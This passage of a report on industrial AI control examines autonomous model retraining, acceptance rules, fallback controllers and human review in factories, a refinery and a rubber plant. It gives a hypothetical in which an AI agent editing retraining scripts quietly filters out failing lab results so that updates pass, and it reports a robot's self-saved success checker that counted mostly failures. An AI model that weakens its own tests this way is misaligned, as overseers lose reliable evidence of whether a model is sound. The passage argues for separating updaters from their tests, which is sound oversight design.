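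By Usama and Qadir's reasoning, if no condition becomes more than three times as common as it was in the audit, the share of all decisions that change outside the envelope can at most triple. The refinery could calculate this limit for a planned switch to more light crude. It can't calculate one for a condition that never occurred in the audit, because multiplying a frequency of zero still gives zero.

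Balachandran tested a related continuous method under artificial drift. The method's stated range missed the true average in 6.4 per cent of runs when conditions changed smoothly and 15.9 per cent when they changed in bursts, against a target of 5 per cent. Restarting the calculation on recent data cut these rates to almost zero under smooth drift and 6.5 per cent under bursts. Drift in a plant may be milder or worse than in these tests, but restarting would be a sensible precaution during a long period of parallel running. The test then takes longer because restarting discards older cases.

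Monthly retraining also violates the assumption in another way. If the refinery used the same stored year of data to decide whether to accept each version, the versions it kept would gradually become fitted to that year. Usama and Qadir require either fresh data for each decision or a correction that grows rapidly with every update. With one candidate a month and the option of keeping the old version, the correction would divide the permitted error by at least 4,096 at the twelfth update. Fresh readings are more practical. At ten separate cases a day outside the envelope, a month supplies about 300 cases.

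## Retraining that runs without a person approving each update

Under the pre-approval, an engineer at the refinery still confirms every new version and an operator installs it. Two models require 24 approvals a year. Since 2023, some car-parts factories have updated models without such approvals, using a system from Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company. The system decides when to retrain a model, trains and tests the replacement, and puts it in control of the process. Liveline's staff described it in September 2026 in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*.

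### How the Liveline system works

The factories process polymers. Typical inputs are barrel temperature and screw speed, and typical outputs are melt temperature and part dimensions. Each product on a line has two models, a process model and a control policy. The process model takes the last 120 time steps of readings and predicts the next 30 steps of output. The control policy chooses the machine's settings and is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries settings on the process model, loses points as the predicted output moves away from its target, and loses more if the output goes outside the specification.

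A retraining cycle has seven stages:

1. The system collects sensor data and rejects unsuitable batches, such as those with fewer than 1,000 samples. It rejects 8 to 12 per cent of them.
2. It trains several process models with different architectures.
3. It tests these on production runs that it kept out of training, and keeps the best. If none passes, it selects other data and tries once more before leaving the line to a conventional controller.
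4. It trains several control policies against the winning process model, using different learning algorithms.
5. It tests the policies and keeps the best. If none passes, the conventional controller runs the line.
6. It sends the winner to the controllers beside the line.
7. It watches for drift. Once a week, a program called the Conductor goes through all the pairs in a factory and starts a new cycle where one is due.

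A retraining cycle is due when performance falls below that factory's thresholds, the equipment has changed, or enough new data has accumulated. Training takes one to two hours for each of the two models.

Liveline manages over 200 pairs on ten production lines. It averages 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter, and 78 per cent of retrained models pass their tests. Changes to equipment or process, such as the replacement of a tool, triggered 68 per cent of the cycles, and falling performance triggered the rest. A factory may already review equipment and process changes, and adding a question about the models to that review would take little work.

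### What the results support

Liveline measures stability with Cpk, the distance from the average output to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. A steadier process therefore has a higher Cpk.

| Control | Average index | Gain over no control |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulated) | 2.63 | |
| Conventional controller | 3.05 | 16% |
| Learned policy | 3.37 to 3.81 | 28 to 45% |

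The 10 to 25 per cent gain over the conventional controller is the more useful figure, since few factories would run such a process with no control at all. The figure for no control is also only a prediction, made by Liveline's own process model from the recorded settings. Some of the other figures presumably come from simulation too, because the comparison uses identical production runs and a real run happens only once.

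All the authors work for Liveline, which funded the project, and the data come from its internal dashboards. The company attributes no safety incidents to the models, but it doesn't give the number of operating hours, so an upper limit on the incident rate can't be calculated. The safety record also covers the whole system, including the controller that takes over from the models.

### The fallback controller

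That controller is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry. It calculates each correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. It runs continuously alongside the learned policy and takes over if the policy is unavailable or outputs a setting outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. It has taken over while one model was replacing another, and in an early installation where the policy's settings went beyond what the operators were comfortable with, and production continued each time.

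A good fallback makes it easier to refuse an update. When no policy passes Liveline's tests, the line runs on PID control, and the stability index is about 10 to 20 per cent lower than with a learned policy. That loss is small enough for a factory to keep its tests strict. If the only alternative were a shutdown, the people in charge would be under pressure to accept a doubtful model.

The fallback does not correct a setting that is wrong but within range. If the range for a barrel temperature is 180 to 220 °C and the right setting is 195, a policy could hold it at 210 for weeks. The fallback also needs maintenance, as the refinery's tray change showed. Operators need to practice running the plant without AI, since CISA and its co-authors warn that staff who rely heavily on it may lose the skills to do so.

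### How many updates a person could review

Liveline gives its retraining rate per product, but it is unclear whether the rate applies once to each product or separately to each pair of product and line. Its example plant has 20 products, 10 lines and over 200 such pairs.

| | 20 products | 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per quarter | 64 | 640 |
| Cycles per working day | 1 | 10 |
| Time for each, with one full-time reviewer | A day | About 50 minutes |

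With a day for each update, an engineer could repeat the tests, study the runs where the old and new policies differ most, and ask an operator about them. In 50 minutes, the engineer could find out what triggered the retraining, confirm that the data belong to the right product, compare the scores with the previous version's, and look at two or three runs. If the engineer skipped the candidates that fail their tests, there would be about an hour for each of the others.

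Neither pace leaves room for a long trial, since at 3.2 cycles a quarter a new cycle starts about every four weeks.

One quick check is to see which inputs a model depends on most. Ashraf and colleagues tracked this through successive updates of their power-plant models. The same air temperature stayed the most influential input, except for a brief period when the models had little data from the new conditions and another temperature gained influence. A reviewer who saw a new input at the top would have a reason to stop the update. But an unchanged ranking is weak evidence that an update is sound, since some of these updated models were much less accurate than others.

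The plant could also audit its tests by having people examine one update in ten, chosen at random. Suppose 32 of the 640 updates (5 per cent) have a fault that a careful reviewer would notice. A sample of 64 has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so the reviewers would almost certainly discover that the tests let faults through. But they would find only about three of the 32 faulty updates, and the rest would stay in service until someone traced them.

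### The acceptance rule becomes the part to protect

If no person judges the individual model, the rule that accepts it matters more than any one set of parameters. Liveline scores each candidate policy like this:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × stability index − 0.5 × distance from the operators' settings

The last term compares the settings the policy suggests with those the operators used. Liveline chose the three weights at one factory, using records of which policies the operators had accepted, and has kept them fixed since.

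Suppose two candidates earn the same reward. Their scores without it are:

| Candidate | Stability index | Distance | Score with a weight of 0.5 | Score with a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.57 |
| B | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.60** |

Lowering one weight from 0.5 to 0.3 switches control of the line from model A to model B. Anyone who can edit that weight can therefore choose which model runs without changing the model files or invalidating their signatures.

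Several other settings carry the same power:

| Setting | What a change can do |
|---|---|
| Pass marks | Let weaker candidates reach the line |
| Trigger thresholds | Keep a degraded model in service, or start many more cycles |
| Limits on training data | Admit runs that do not represent the product |
| Choice of test runs | Make the test easier |
| Output limits | Delay the moment when the fallback takes over |

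Each retraining cycle is another chance for a faulty model to pass. If one cycle in 20 lets a faulty model through, there is about an even chance that at least one will get through in a year with 13 cycles.

These are the items to put under restricted access and separation of duties. Liveline adjusts its retraining thresholds for each factory, because a threshold that suits one can be too sensitive or too lenient for another. Liveline doesn't say who may change them. Such changes should be rare enough to review fully, even in a plant with 640 cycles a quarter.

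The reviewers could also test a proposed rule before adopting it. They would apply it to last quarter's candidates, list the lines where it would have selected a different model, and examine those models. This requires the old test results but no new training. However, Liveline's system discards the losing candidates.

A protected rule can still be a poor one. The main evidence for Liveline's distance term is a six-month trial at one factory. With the term switched off, operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies, although these had met every accuracy and stability threshold. The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23 per cent of 15 isn't a whole number (three would be 20 per cent and four would be 27). Operators may also dislike and override a good setting, so an override doesn't prove that the setting was bad.

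The published formula also has a gap. It averages the differences before taking the magnitude, so a policy that ran 5 degrees too hot half the time and 5 degrees too cold the other half would show zero distance from the operators.

A larger concern is that the policy was trained on the same process model whose predictions supply the reward, so errors in the model can make a bad policy look good. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that improve themselves. Long training inside a learned simulator kept raising the predicted reward while the robot's success on real hardware fell. A plant could guard against this by adding to the rule a comparison of each policy's predicted results with what the line produced in the policy's first days of use.

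### Updaters that could weaken their own tests

In 2026 several robotics groups argued that a program that proposes changes must have no control over the tests used to evaluate them. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, applied this principle to the software around a four-legged inspection robot. The software uses records of past missions to propose changes to its own task templates and recovery rules. A change must pass fixed regression checks and receive a release authorisation before it goes in, and the updating process isn't permitted to weaken the gate that confirms completed work. The robot carried out a real warehouse inspection, but the demonstration didn't measure whether the changes improved its performance.

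Luo and colleagues propose dividing authority further. The updater would get only the permissions its current experiment needs, while a separate service would keep control of emergency stops, operating limits, safety-critical calibration and release approval.

Their review also covers what happens when the judge is unreliable. In one simulation, a robot exploring on its own saved a program for recognising success, but about 91 per cent of the 699 later attempts that the program counted as successes had failed. The robot finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent in two runs without the program. In another simulation, an AI agent revised a robot's control software. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only those that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51 to 67 per cent.

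These are robots rather than plants, but plants face the same danger, and it doesn't require a hostile program. Suppose the refinery lets an AI agent edit the retraining scripts and asks it to get more updates through. The agent notices that a few high-load laboratory results cause most of the failures, and adds a filter that removes them as outliers. The next version passes. The pass mark is the same, but the agent has weakened the test by changing its data. So the agent should be unable to alter the held-back results, the script that prepares them, the score, the limits (including any leakage limit) or the step that installs a version. It can propose changes to these, and people can review its proposals as they would a colleague's.

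Locking the tests also locks in any errors they contain. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents first build a robot's safety limits and success checks with human feedback, then improve its control policy against those checks. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a frozen check of this kind passes its errors on to every change it judges. A refinery whose locked test relied on a faulty analyser would approve a faulty estimator every month. People therefore have to revise the tests from time to time, between updates and under full review.

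In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) tried a similar division on equipment closer to a plant, a laboratory loop with the main parts of a pressurised-water reactor. Their model forecasts 77 temperatures, pressures and flows ten seconds ahead. Five AI agents monitored its errors, suggested retraining and could recommend a veto, but fixed rules determined whether a new model replaced the old one. The new model had to lower the average error without making large errors worse.

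On two recordings of conditions that the model had not trained on, the frozen model had an average error of 7.06. Updating the model with fixed rules and no agents reduced the error to 6.54, and using the five agents with the same rules reduced it to 5.72. The evidence for updating over freezing is stronger than the evidence for agents over fixed rules alone, because the uncertainty ranges of the updating methods overlapped. The model only made forecasts and did not control anything.

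### Plants where people decide on each version

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses a learned controller on a distillation column at Yokkaichi. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa says it developed the controller's algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 (Yokogawa, 2022).

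Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes the slow introduction of a reinforcement-learning controller. The controller learned on a simulator, and engineers trained it further if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still active.

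It first ran alone for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside the specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then ran through a winter and a summer, and used 40 per cent less steam to control the level than manual operation had. By September 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

The model has changed in that time, but people made the changes. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version, revised using the plant's data, that went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the old version may still have worked when the engineers improved it. When Yokogawa interviewed staff, they were building another version and planned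 to return to the current one if the new one failed.

The same staff valued the controller because it sometimes moved the valves in ways no person would have thought of. Those moves would have lowered its score under Liveline's method. The operators at Yokkaichi watched the controller for six months, which gave them time to learn whether its unfamiliar behaviour was good. A factory that retrains every four weeks cannot watch each version for that long, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour is a reasonable substitute, although some improvements will also be rejected.

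Fermilab's plans for its particle accelerators are more cautious. Miceli and colleagues place most of the laboratory's current automation at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 (constant human involvement) to 4 (very little). They want a sign-off before any model goes into production, and two named owners for each automated function. People would respond to a model's alarms and decide whether to adjust its thresholds, retrain it or replace it, though the laboratory may automate this later. Staff would treat a language model's output as a suggestion that needs oversight and testing. The document is a statement of requirements, so it has no evidence yet of how well the arrangement works.

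The study of the Sahiwal coal-fired power plant by Ashraf and colleagues, two of whom work there, falls between these cases. A person chose the error limit, but an update started automatically when a model's error repeatedly crossed it. The models did not control any equipment. Collecting data for an update took longer than computing. Each update needed the batch of data in which the model had failed and the one before it, which together covered 10 to 16 days of readings, while tuning and training the original models took less than 20 minutes each.

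### Fixed models and self-updating models

A long review can be worthwhile for a fixed model. Six months of supervised use is reasonable for a controller that then runs for years, but makes no sense for one that lasts four weeks. Each month without trouble also adds evidence about the version in service, while after retraining much of the evidence concerns a model that is no longer running. Operators learn how a fixed model behaves, and the safeguards around it stay matched to it. Luo and colleagues note that any update can invalidate protections that people designed for the earlier version.

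The argument for frequent retraining is that plant conditions change, as they did at Sahiwal. In the reactor loop, the frozen model's error exceeded the warning level in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent with agents and updating. Liveline's factories face new batches of material, worn tools and seasonal weather, so a model that was never retrained there would operate much of the time in conditions not covered by its training data. Having several candidates compete also helps, because the Sahiwal results showed that no single updating method is always best.

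Whether automatic acceptance is justified depends largely on how fast the plant changes compared with how long a proper review takes. The column at Yokkaichi makes one product, and the plant continuously measures the liquid level that its controller works to, so the controller can correct some of its own errors. This may partly explain why it has needed so few versions. The refinery's estimator has no continuous measurement of butane content to correct against, only laboratory results. It needs retraining more often, but an engineer can still review each of its 24 updates a year, and a plant with so few updates gains little from removing that review. Automatic acceptance is easiest to justify where there are too many updates to review individually, a tested fallback is running, and a bad model can be detected within hours. Liveline's factories appear to meet these conditions.

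### The joint guidance on active control

CISA and its co-authors advise owners to limit AI's active control of a plant "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. Where AI is updating control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as points at which people can step in. They also want owners to have a way back to conventional or manual control, and to add the AI's possible failures and the steps for bypassing it to existing safety and incident procedures.

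The guidance does not specify who should approve an update. Liveline's system follows much of the rest of the guidance, since it retrains on new data, tests before deployment and keeps a conventional controller running. Its operators can override a policy, but only after it has taken control.

Approving a model's actions is separate from approving its updates, and the advice on active control mainly covers actions. The controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves with nobody confirming each movement, but people examined every version before it went into service. A plant could do the reverse, with an operator confirming each setting a model recommends while a program replaces the model every month. That plant would have a human in the loop by most readings of the guidance. But the operator would have learned from earlier versions when to trust the recommendations, and might not know that the model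 had changed.
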